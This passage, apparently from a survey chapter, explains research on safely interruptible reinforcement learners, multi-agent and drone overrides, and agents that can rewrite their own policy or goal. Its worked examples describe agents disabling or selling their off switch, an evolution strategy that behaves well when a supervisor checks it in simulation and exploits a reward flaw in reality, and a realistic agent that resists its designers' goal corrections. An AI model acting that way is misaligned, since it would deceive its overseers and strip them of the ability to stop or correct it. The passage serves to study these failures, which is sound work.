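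In the two-state example, Sarsa and Q-learning give different values to taking a in state 1. As θ approaches 1, the agent nearly always takes b in state 2. This gives no reward, and no state is worth more than 2 afterwards, so Sarsa values it at no more than 0.5 × 2 = 1. Its estimate for taking a in state 1 is then at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in state 2, which is 2, so its estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

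| Learning rule | Value of a in state 1 | Value of b in state 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | a |
| Sarsa | At most 1.5 | 1.8 | b |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | a |

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with Safe Sarsa, which uses the same formula but draws the next action a′ at random from the agent's base policy in state s′, whatever the agent actually does there. In the numerical example from the first section, the estimate after the operator's override was 5.68 for Sarsa and 6.4 for Q-learning. If Safe Sarsa explores 10 per cent of the time, choosing between carrying on and stopping with equal probability, it draws "carry on" with probability 0.95 and its new estimate is 6.36 on average. This calculation doesn't use θ, so the estimates converge to the same values as they would without interruptions, and Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense (Theorem 17).

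Ignoring the agent's actual next action can also be a disadvantage. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, after which it acts at random 90 per cent of the time and takes much longer to reach its goal. Rainbow with its Q-learning update drank the whisky, because it valued the drunken state as if it could walk straight to the goal from there. With a Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the flask. In principle, Safe Sarsa should handle both problems, since it draws a′ from a policy that includes the agent's own random exploration but excludes the operator's interruptions.

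### How quickly the switch can become reliable

If θ were 1 from the beginning and an operator always interrupted the agent in some state, the agent's estimates for the other actions there would stay wrong. The agent has to ignore some interruptions to learn which action would be best without the operator.

Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that leave enough room for this. In the first, both probabilities depend on n, the number of visits to the state so far:

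ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. For the agent to try a particular action that it doesn't currently rate highest, and that the interruption policy never takes, it must ignore the interruption, decide to explore, and then pick that action out of the m available. The probability of all this on the nth visit is

(c′/√n) × (c/√n) × (1/m) = cc′/(mn)

The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the agent tries the action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ both shrank as 1/n, the probability would shrink as 1/n², the corresponding sum would be finite, and the agent would eventually stop trying the action.

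"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. With two actions and both constants equal to 1, the agent ignores about 200 of the first 10,000 interruptions in a given state, and tries its less favoured action only about seven times in a million visits. The first few interruptions are the least reliable, because θ starts at 0. A designer could set c′ to 0.01, so that the agent obeys 99 per cent of the time from the first visit. The theorem would still hold, but it would take more than 10⁸⁶ visits before the agent could be expected to try the less favoured action once.

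The second schedule uses the total number of steps t and is the same in every state, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. If c′ is 1, the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. The slow rise makes the method awkward for emergency stops, since an agent is most likely to need stopping early in its training.

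### An ideal agent in any deterministic environment

Q-learning and Sarsa need a small world where every mistake is reversible. To find out whether safe interruptibility is possible more generally, Orseau and Armstrong study history-based agents in any deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. They use an agent from Lattimore and Hutter's paper instead of AIXI, because AIXI eventually stops exploring and is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

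This agent has a list of all computable deterministic environments. It follows the best policy for the first one that agrees with everything it has observed, and occasionally explores by acting at random for log t steps. In the original version, a burst of exploration begins at time t with probability 1/t, so θ would have to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), reaching only about 0.62 after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise this probability to about 1/(2√t) and can then use θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which is about 0.93 after a million steps. With this change, and another that simplifies the proof, they show that the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense (Theorem 18).

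The proof first shows that the agent switches models only finitely many times. It moves down the list when an observation contradicts its current model, and it can never move past the true environment, so it must settle on some model. The agent also uses that model's policy except during short bursts. The first million steps contain about 1,000 bursts of at most 14 steps each, or no more than about 1.4 per cent of the steps, and this share shrinks towards zero.

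The remaining possibility is that the agent has settled on a wrong model, whose policy is noticeably worse than the best one on a lasting share of steps. Some short sequence of actions would then expose the error. The agent performs this sequence if it starts a burst at the right moment, picks the right actions, and isn't interrupted. The schedules set a lower bound on the probability of each condition, and the combined probabilities sum to infinity over time. The agent will therefore almost surely perform the sequence at some point and reject the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on it.

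No computer could run this agent. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this is unavoidable for a deterministic policy, because if a program computes the agent's choices, another program can serve as an environment that predicts each choice and rewards only the alternatives. They also proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all these environments, at least with a computable discount function. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoided the second limit with an agent that explores at random. Its probability of exploring falls to zero, but slowly enough that it never stops exploring. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal even in computable environments that involve chance. Theorem 18 does not cover this agent or those environments.

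Orseau and Armstrong present their theorem as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. The theorem does show that great ability to learn and plan does not by itself produce resistance. But the agent plans as if it will carry out whatever actions it chooses. Its models predict how the environment will respond to those actions, and the override is not part of the environment. An equally capable agent that took the override into account would calculate the int-optimal policy.

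### Limits of the guarantee

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, describes the guarantee as "algorithm-specific and asymptotic". The theorems don't limit how long the bias from interruptions lasts, and the exploration schedules show that it could last far longer than any real training run. An agent could therefore avoid its operators for as long as it is in use and still satisfy the definition.

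The standard of optimality is also weak in environments where mistakes are permanent. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent trapped in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. An asymptotically optimal agent must also keep trying everything to be sure of missing nothing. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Losing that ability would mean a severe loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world. The proof of Theorem 18 relies on infinitely many uninterrupted bursts of exploration, so it may not hold if an operator interrupts dangerous exploration to prevent these outcomes.

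This assumes the reward function is correct. If people carry the warehouse robot in because rain damages it, and the designers forgot to include the damage in the reward, the interruptions contain information the robot ought to use. A safely interruptible robot will keep going out into the rain, and someone will have to stop it every time. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots under the opposite assumption, that the true reward is unknown and a supervisor stops the robot when something bad happens. They train the robot to avoid interventions, with a penalty of 1 for each emergency stop.

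That approach can fail because many useless policies also avoid interventions. When a supervisor stopped a simulated lander only for descending too fast near the ground, an existing method that just minimises interventions taught it to stay away from the ground altogether. Pronovost and colleagues get better results by also keeping the learned policy close to an earlier one that contains some knowledge of the task. Whether an agent should learn from an interruption depends on why people interrupt it. A single agent may face some interruptions it should learn from and others it shouldn't, and Orseau and Armstrong's scheme cannot distinguish them.

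The scheme also gives the agent no reason to keep its off switch working. For the agent with the off switch in the first section, running for ever is worth 10. If that agent acts as though no one will interrupt it, it values leaving the switch alone at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and disabling it at 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is an improvement on the ordinary agent, which disabled the switch, but the agent now leaves the switch alone only because disabling it would use up a step that earns a reward of 1. If it could earn 1.5 on that step by selling the switch for parts, it would value selling at 1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5, and it would sell.

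Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, raises the related objection that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about the code implementing the override would have no reason to want that code to keep existing. Yudkowsky adds that the method only changes what the agent learns after an actual interruption, so it does not help with an agent that foresees its first interruption. The strength of this objection depends on what the agent knows about itself. Orseau and Armstrong's model does not let the agent inspect or rewrite the interruption operator, so their theorems do not address an agent that can.

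In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) states a stronger restriction, that the approach requires state spaces that leave out both the agent and the shutdown signal. Leaving out the agent seems right, but the signal can stay, because the initiation function can depend on anything in the agent's history, including a signal from the operator. The grid that Leike and colleagues used even contained a button for disabling interruptions. The model does have to leave out any way for the agent to change how it responds to the signal.

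Recent policy documents use "interruptibility" more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. The document advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. An agent could satisfy Orseau and Armstrong's definition without meeting this standard. An agent with a well-protected switch could also meet the standard despite having learned to avoid situations where people use the switch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with which Armstrong was also affiliated, announced the work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), which presents it as formalising one piece of corrigibility. The work covers interventions in an agent's actions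 but not changes to its goal.

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all learning algorithms could be made safely interruptible as easily as Sarsa. They mention policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly according to how well it performs. Leike and colleagues say that policy gradient, a widely used method of this type, is not safely interruptible without modification. It makes actions more likely when high reward follows them, so an interruption that lowers the reward also discourages the actions that led up to it. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible by replacing its estimate of the next action's value, but policy gradient has no separate estimate to replace. Later work extends the analysis. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) covers several agents, and *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois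 and Everitt, 2021) covers other ways of modifying an agent's actions.

Scheduled interruptions may need a different approach. Suppose operators shut a robot down for an hour at two o'clock every morning. They would like it to put down whatever it is carrying a few minutes earlier, which it can do only if it expects the shutdown and plans for it. Under safe interruptibility, however, the robot should behave as if the shutdown will never come, so it should not put its load down early.

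## Interruption with several agents, deep networks and partial observation

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa cover a single agent that observes the full state and keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair. Few practical systems meet these conditions. Robots share roads and warehouses with other robots, neural networks have replaced tables, and sensors capture only part of the state. Each of these differences gives interruptions a new way to affect behaviour.

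### When one agent's interruption changes what another learns

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi and colleagues) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn from a reward for going fast and a penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore earns the most reward by tailgating, despite the small penalty. Adam's controls still work, but if he needs to slow down because of snow, he can't do so safely.

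Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, and for it Adam's braking is part of the environment, as the rescues from the rain were for the warehouse robot.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over either. It compares an agent's policy with the optimal one, but the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and agents that learn at the same time may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead define dynamic safe interruptibility by what the agents learn from each step. It has two conditions, which must hold however the operators choose to interrupt:

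- For some sequence of bounds θ that rises to 1, the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often. (θ is the chance that an agent obeys an interruption.)
- Given the current Q-tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update to a Q-table does not depend on θ.

The definition does not limit how often each situation comes up. Suppose two robots must either both keep left or both keep right, and operators repeatedly push them left. The robots get more practice at keeping left and may settle on it, even though interruptions haven't distorted any single update.

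The exploration condition is harder to meet with more agents, because in the worst case all of them must ignore an interruption and explore on the same step. For a single agent, ε and 1 − θ could both shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. For m agents, both can shrink as 1 divided by the 2m-th root of n, since the chance that all m agents ignore an interruption and explore is then proportional to 1/n. (The paper prints the m-th root, which makes this chance proportional to 1/n², too small to meet the condition.) With ten agents and all constants equal to 1, each agent would still ignore 63 per cent of interruptions after 10,000 visits, compared with 1 per cent for a single agent. The logarithmic schedule from the single-agent case works for any number of agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice, where operators don't try to interrupt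 every agent at every step.

Whether the agents meet the condition on updates depends on what they can observe. A joint-action learner sees every agent's action and keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions, while an independent learner sees only its own action and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

The proof that independent learners fail uses a game in which agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Suppose b has learned to choose 0 but picks at random 20 per cent of the time. It then chooses 0 on 90 per cent of steps, so a values its own action 0 at 0.9. If b's operator then interrupts b with probability θ = 0.9 and makes it choose 1, b chooses 0 on only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of steps. Q-learning protects a only from the effects of its own interruptions, so a's estimate for action 0 falls towards 0.09.

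A joint-action learner would record a value of 1 for the combination (0, 0) and 0 for (0, 1) however often the operator steps in, because interruptions change only how often each combination occurs. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners are dynamically safely interruptible if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule, meaning that neither the update formula nor the data depends on θ once the joint action is known. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't, because its data include the next action, which an operator may have forced.

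Joint-action learning scales poorly, though, because ten agents with four actions each have about a million combinations of actions in every state. The theorem also covers only the estimates, so an agent that chooses its action by predicting what the others will do could still respond to their interruptions.

Independent learners need a signal after each step indicating whether an operator interrupted any agent, so that they can discard the interrupted steps. In the matching game, b acted on its own in all the remaining steps, so it chose 0 in 90 per cent of them and a's estimate returns to 0.9. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding the interrupted steps restores dynamic safe interruptibility.

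Deleting interrupted episodes failed in the previous section because the operators interrupted according to how an episode was going, so the deletions removed the bad outcomes. In this model, the interruption takes effect before the agent acts. Given the state and the joint action, the reward and the next state don't depend on whether there was an interruption, so deleting the step doesn't favour any outcome. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that deleting steps according to where they lead would introduce bias. If someone deletes every step that ends in a particular state, the agents will conclude that they can't reach it.

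The proof also assumes that the agents observe the full state. Suppose Adam brakes when he sees ice that Bob's car can't detect. If Bob's car discards the steps in which Adam brakes, most of its remaining experience comes from dry roads, and it will underestimate how dangerous the road is.

### Which algorithms ignore an override

Langlois and Everitt return to a single agent but allow many more kinds of override. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is an ordinary MDP with one addition, the function

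P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the behaviour that results the empirical policy. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are a special case. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who checks what the agent would do elsewhere before letting it act, as well as faulty motors and errors introduced by compressing a neural network.

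Langlois and Everitt find three kinds of response to an override:

- Q-learning ignores it. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, its estimates converge to the optimal values for the MDP without overrides. The same is true of Virtual Sarsa, which is essentially Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa.
- Ordinary Sarsa, here called Empirical Sarsa, anticipates overrides of its later actions but chooses its present action as if nothing will change it.
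- Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a whole policy and keep the ones that earn the most, counteract overrides of present and later actions alike.

Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict these responses. Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, but they respond in three different ways, and Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

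A small experiment shows all three responses. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. In reality, completing the task properly earns 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3. In the simulation, these actions earn 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each one learned the same policy in every run. The expected rewards below follow from these rules.

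| Policy | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

The Q-learning agent keeps trying to exploit the flaw, even though the supervisor catches it every time it reaches the real task. Empirical Sarsa predicts the abort and stays in the simulation, where nobody checks. The evolution strategy finds a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, despite earning the least, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis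 of the same model, also observes that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal for the agent. An agent that is easy to supervise in this way earns −2.6 when 2.7 is available, so a developer who compares algorithms only by reward would reject it.

Another problem with Empirical Sarsa is that it may never settle on a policy. In one example, the override applies only if the agent is certain to choose action 3. While the agent might still choose another action, action 3 has the highest value, but once it is certain to choose action 3, the override makes that action worse than action 1. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a different problem. It behaved unlike any of the other algorithms, and they left the explanation to later work.

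### The gridworld experiments

In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested the contrast between Q-learning and on-policy methods on neural networks. Their agents moved one cell at a time around a small grid, lost 1 point per step, and earned 50 for reaching a goal. Each episode lasted at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch environment, the agent must pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. The direct route takes 8 steps. It scores 50 − 8 = 42 points without an interruption and −100 with one, for an average of −29. A detour to a button that disables the interruption makes the route 12 steps and guarantees 50 − 12 = 38 points. Pressing the button therefore scores higher on average, but Leike and colleagues want the agent to leave it alone, so their hidden safety score counts only the episodes without an interruption, where the direct route scores 42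 and the detour 38.

In the whisky-and-gold environment, the whisky flask is worth 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, which makes it act mostly at random. Walking around the flask to the gold takes 6 steps and earns 44 points.

Rainbow and A2C were recent designs at the time. Rainbow uses a neural network in place of a Q-table, and A2C trains a policy directly, with a second estimate of how well the policy is doing. Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. Rainbow drank the whisky unless it used a Sarsa update, and A2C was not run on the whisky grid because it doesn't explore in the way that the flask disrupts.

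Rainbow's result also depended on how many steps of reward it learned from at once. The full version learns from several consecutive steps, which brings some of the agent's actual behaviour into its estimates. Leike and colleagues turned this off because, with three-step updates, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Multi-step learning would probably also have made the agent sensitive to interruptions, so calling an agent "off-policy" is not enough to show that it ignores its off switch.

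When Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with tables instead of networks, every algorithm failed one of them. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Virtual Sarsa failed the whisky test even though it takes account of the agent's own exploration, because the whisky in this version replaces the agent's actions after it has chosen them. Virtual Sarsa therefore ignores the effect, as it would ignore an operator's interruption.

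A designer can fix this by changing which action the agent records. If it records the action it proposed while drunk, the stumbling becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. This works only if the override depends only on the state and the action the agent chooses there. The designer also has to decide in advance which disturbances the agent should plan for and which it should ignore.

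Researchers have since run the same grids on language models, which can plan a route without any training in the grid. The theorems about update rules do not apply to models used this way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the grids without explaining the goal or the rewards. On the off-switch grid, average safety scores ranged from −46 for GPT-4.1-mini to 41 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so a score of −46 means the model hardly ever reached the goal, and is little evidence of whether it would disable an off switch. Qwen's score is close to the ideal 42, but its written reasoning showed it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect.

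Çağatan and Zhao count the whisky grid as nearly solved, but this may overstate the result. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, while routes that avoid the whisky earn at most 44 on the original grid, so the model probably drank the whisky in some episodes and still reached the gold.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described the layout and mechanics to the models but not which behaviour was safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route and pressed the button, both with fixed instructions and when it could review its results and rewrite its instructions based on reward alone. It switched to the 8-step route when it also received a bare warning each time it stepped on the button. Gemini 3 Flash's results on this grid were too erratic to separate the methods. Both models learned to avoid the whisky from reward alone, because drinking it lowered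 their score. Reward does not discourage pressing the button, because pressing it raises the score. The warnings worked because whoever set them up already knew that the button mattered.

### Handing control back to a network with memory

An override can also cause trouble after training. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied how well a trained drone flies in simulation once a supervisor returns control to it.

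The drone crosses a 20-metre square shared with up to ten other aircraft. It tracks at most the three nearest, and its data are often late or missing. It sees the direction of its destination for 5 steps and then not for the next 40. It therefore needs memory. Using a network without memory, the drone reached its destination only about 10 per cent of the time with just three other aircraft, while a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at every step, learned to handle ten.

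Conrad and colleagues model this as a partially observable MAMDP. The policy depends on the observation history instead of the full state, and the recurrent network compresses that history into its memory. During an override, the supervisor steers while the network keeps updating its memory and proposing turns that the drone does not make. The supervisor's commands always take effect, so θ is 1.

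Conrad and colleagues ran each simulated flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an interruption and once without. They also trained simple linear models to read facts, such as the distance to the nearest aircraft, from the network's memory. After an interruption these models became less accurate, especially for facts about the past, which new observations can't replace. In the quarter of flights where accuracy fell least, 39 per cent of missions failed that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 54 per cent in the quarter where it fell most. A linear model can miss information that the network has stored in another form, so the drop in accuracy is only indirect evidence of forgetting.

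To test the effect of memory more directly, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory of an interrupted drone into its uninterrupted twin without changing the twin's position or current observation. The collision rate then rose by 4.6 per cent, so the altered memory does harm by itself, although the change in flight path also contributes. The two effects can reinforce each other, because a poor turn leads to different observations, which alter the memory again.

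Long interruptions did more harm than several short ones. Four 5-step interruptions caused about 30 per cent of missions to fail, while a single 20-step interruption caused 48 per cent to fail. Resetting the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more common, since it erased information the drone still needed. Hiding or freezing the observations during the override did not reliably help.

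The three remedies all tell the network which action it last proposed and whether a supervisor replaced it. They differ in how this information reaches the memory:

- The dual-feature design processes the information separately from the sensor data, then feeds both into one memory.
- The dual-memory design gives it a memory of its own.
- The gated design uses it to strengthen, weaken or shift each piece of sensor data before that enters the memory.

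With interruptions at scheduled times, the share of flights in which an interruption caused a collision after handback fell from 15 per cent with the ordinary recurrent network to 4 to 6 per cent. The share of missions lost to an interruption fell from 23 per cent to 7 to 14 per cent. The largest reductions, about 74 and 69 per cent, came with no loss of performance in uninterrupted flights. The ordinary network had trained with the same interruptions, so that training alone does not explain the gain.

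The designs' results varied more when the supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came within 2 metres. The dual-feature design lost about 24 per cent of missions and the gated design 29 per cent, but the dual-memory design lost 47 per cent, little better than the ordinary network. In a test with one human operator and 40 flights per design, losses fell from about 65 per cent to between 21 and 25 per cent. These results all come from a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and Conrad and colleagues say that more training runs would make them more robust.

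A drone that remembers past overrides can still be safely interruptible, as long as it doesn't learn to avoid future ones. The training method partly prevents this by leaving overridden steps out of the update to the drone's choice of actions, so those steps don't directly reinforce or discourage any action. However, the network's estimates of future reward still include what happens under the supervisor. In training, the interruptions came at random times, so the drone couldn't avoid them. If it trained with a supervisor who reacts to nearby traffic, it could influence when the supervisor steps in, and might learn to avoid being overridden.

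## Agents that can rewrite their own policy or goal

In models of interruption, people override an agent's actions, but nobody changes its policy or goal. An agent that can edit its own code could replace either one. Omohundro argued informally that a rational agent would keep its goal. To test that argument, researchers needed models in which the agent can choose to rewrite itself.

### Early models

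*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a routine that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. It generates candidate rewrites and switches to one when it proves that switching now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

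A machine that keeps its present code also keeps searching for rewrites. If a rewrite is worth 7, but keeping the present code is worth 8 because further search would lead to a better rewrite, the machine has no reason to take the first one. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its resources and its initial way of searching. The machine's main limit is that it has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, since by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

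Orseau and Ring studied agents that choose their own next program by its expected value. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), they also let the environment read and change the agent's code. They found that, under reasonable circumstances, a reinforcement learning agent in this model behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact.

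Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a short proof that an agent will always keep its policy under certain assumptions (Proposition 4). At each step, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will use next. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility under its present utility function, and changes policy only if that makes expected utility strictly higher. Hibbard also assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program.

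The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better, it would have to do strictly better after at least one possible observation. But the original policy already picks the best available pair of action and further policy after every observation, so no other policy can be strictly better.

Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its beliefs, although the result seems to rule this out too. In his account, the designer defines the agent to update its beliefs from its history, so the agent does not have to choose this updating as a modification.

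### Choosing the next policy or utility function

Everitt and colleagues also treat an action as a pair, made up of a world action, such as a chess move, and a choice about the agent's next self. That choice is the agent's next policy in their policy-modification model and its next utility function in their utility-modification model, where the agent's next policy is whatever is optimal for the chosen function. An agent that chooses its current policy or utility function again has not modified itself.

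Self-modification includes accidental changes as well as deliberate reprogramming. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy. In the model, the agent can make almost any modification at any time, which exaggerates a real agent's abilities. If an agent with that much freedom makes only harmless changes, a less capable agent of the same kind will too.

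Everitt and colleagues assume that beliefs and utility functions are modification-independent, meaning that they depend only on the record of world actions and percepts. Two histories with the same world actions and percepts must receive the same utility, even if the agent rewrote itself in one of them, so the utility function cannot directly penalize self-modification. A designer might not want such a penalty anyway, because some modifications are useful, such as one that lets the agent make the same decisions with less computation.

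The agent also needs a way to predict its own future actions. Everitt and colleagues define two probability measures over histories:

- Under the realistic measure, the policy in force at each step chooses that step's action. If the agent replaces its policy today, the replacement acts tomorrow.
- Under the ignorant measure, the original policy chooses every action, whatever modifications the agent has made.

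An agent can thus differ in which policy it expects to act, and also in which utility function it uses to judge the results. Let π be the policy under evaluation and u the present utility function, and let π′ and u′ be the ones that the action selects for the next step. The three value functions are

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = the expected value of u′(hae) + γVπ(hae)

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = the expected value of u(hae) + γVπ(hae)

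Realistic: Q(h, a) = the expected value of u(hae) + γVπ′(hae)

In each formula, V is the value function for that type of agent. The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two use their current one throughout. Only the realistic agent accounts for how a new policy will change its future actions.

### The chess agent in numbers

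The chess agent from the first section can set its utility function to a constant 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 per step. After the modification, every move has the same utility, so the agent plays carelessly and earns 0.1 per step by its original utility function. In the formal model, it can make the change alongside an ordinary move, so it still earns 0.6 on the current step.

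| Agent | Utility function it uses for the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of modifying | Value of not modifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Present | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | New | 1.5 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well, so it calculates a total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 either way. The realistic agent predicts the careless play and judges it by the original goal, which gives 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1/(1 − 0.9)) = 1.5.

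Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic agent's choice. Utility is at most 1 per step, so a policy's value is at most 1/(1 − γ). A policy that always selects the constant function reaches this maximum whatever else it does, and is therefore optimal. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later actions, because careless play also receives a utility of 1 under the new function.

The agent's next actions are less certain. In Everitt and colleagues' worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its false utility and might be hard to stop. But the agent might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down.

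Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent. When two policies make the same moves but select different successors at one step, this agent predicts the same future moves for both, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends on the modification. Every term in the two value sums is therefore equal, so an optimal agent may choose either policy. If it chooses the modification, its actual performance is 1.5 instead of 6.

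A small advantage can turn this indifference into a preference. Suppose, going slightly beyond the model, that the agent can enter the command only together with a move that earns 0.7. The ignorant agent values this at 0.7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.1 and chooses it, although the true value is 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6. A safely interruptible agent similarly plans without taking its operators' overrides into account.

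Designers can build an ignorant agent by accident if they assume that its actions affect only the outside world. Giving the agent a better model of itself may not fix this. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could know about self-modification and still choose its actions with the ignorant value function.

### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

Theorem 16 states that if an agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then after any sequence of percepts, the action its current policy chooses has the same value, by the original utility function, as the action its initial policy would have chosen.

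The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far, and consider a successor policy that would act suboptimally after some percept. The agent could make the same move now but select its initial policy instead, which would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. Because beliefs in this model give every percept a positive probability, the initial policy has a strictly higher expected value, so an optimal agent does not select the worse successor. The same reasoning then applies to the next policy, and so on.

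The agent may still make harmless changes. It can switch to a policy that takes different but equally good actions, or to one that would act badly only in situations that its own choices keep it from reaching.

Theorem 16 is stronger than Hibbard's result, which depends on the rule that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. Under that rule, the ignorant chess agent wouldn't modify itself either, because its value would be 6 either way. Hibbard's argument shows that a non-modifying optimal policy exists, and Everitt and colleagues note that the same is true for ignorant agents. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, a guarantee the designer needs when they don't control how the agent breaks ties.

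Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent performs well almost by definition, because they measure performance with the agent's own value function. The theorem also shows that all the agent's successors will act optimally. It assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it, and it does not rule out the agent tampering with the reward that the chess program sends.

### The cost of a stable goal

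The realistic agent rejects a correction for the same reason that it rejects the bug. Suppose the designers want the chess agent to play instructive games instead of trying to win, and such play would earn 0.3 per step under the original goal. Accepting the new goal is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.3/(1 − 0.9)) = 3.3, compared with 6 for keeping the old one, so the agent would give up as much as 2.7 to prevent the change. Theorem 16 covers only changes that the agent makes itself, but Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent will also resist changes by its designers.

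Learning a goal can cause the same conflict. If designers build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want, the agent judges those future changes by its present function. It may then prefer to become an agent that no longer learns.

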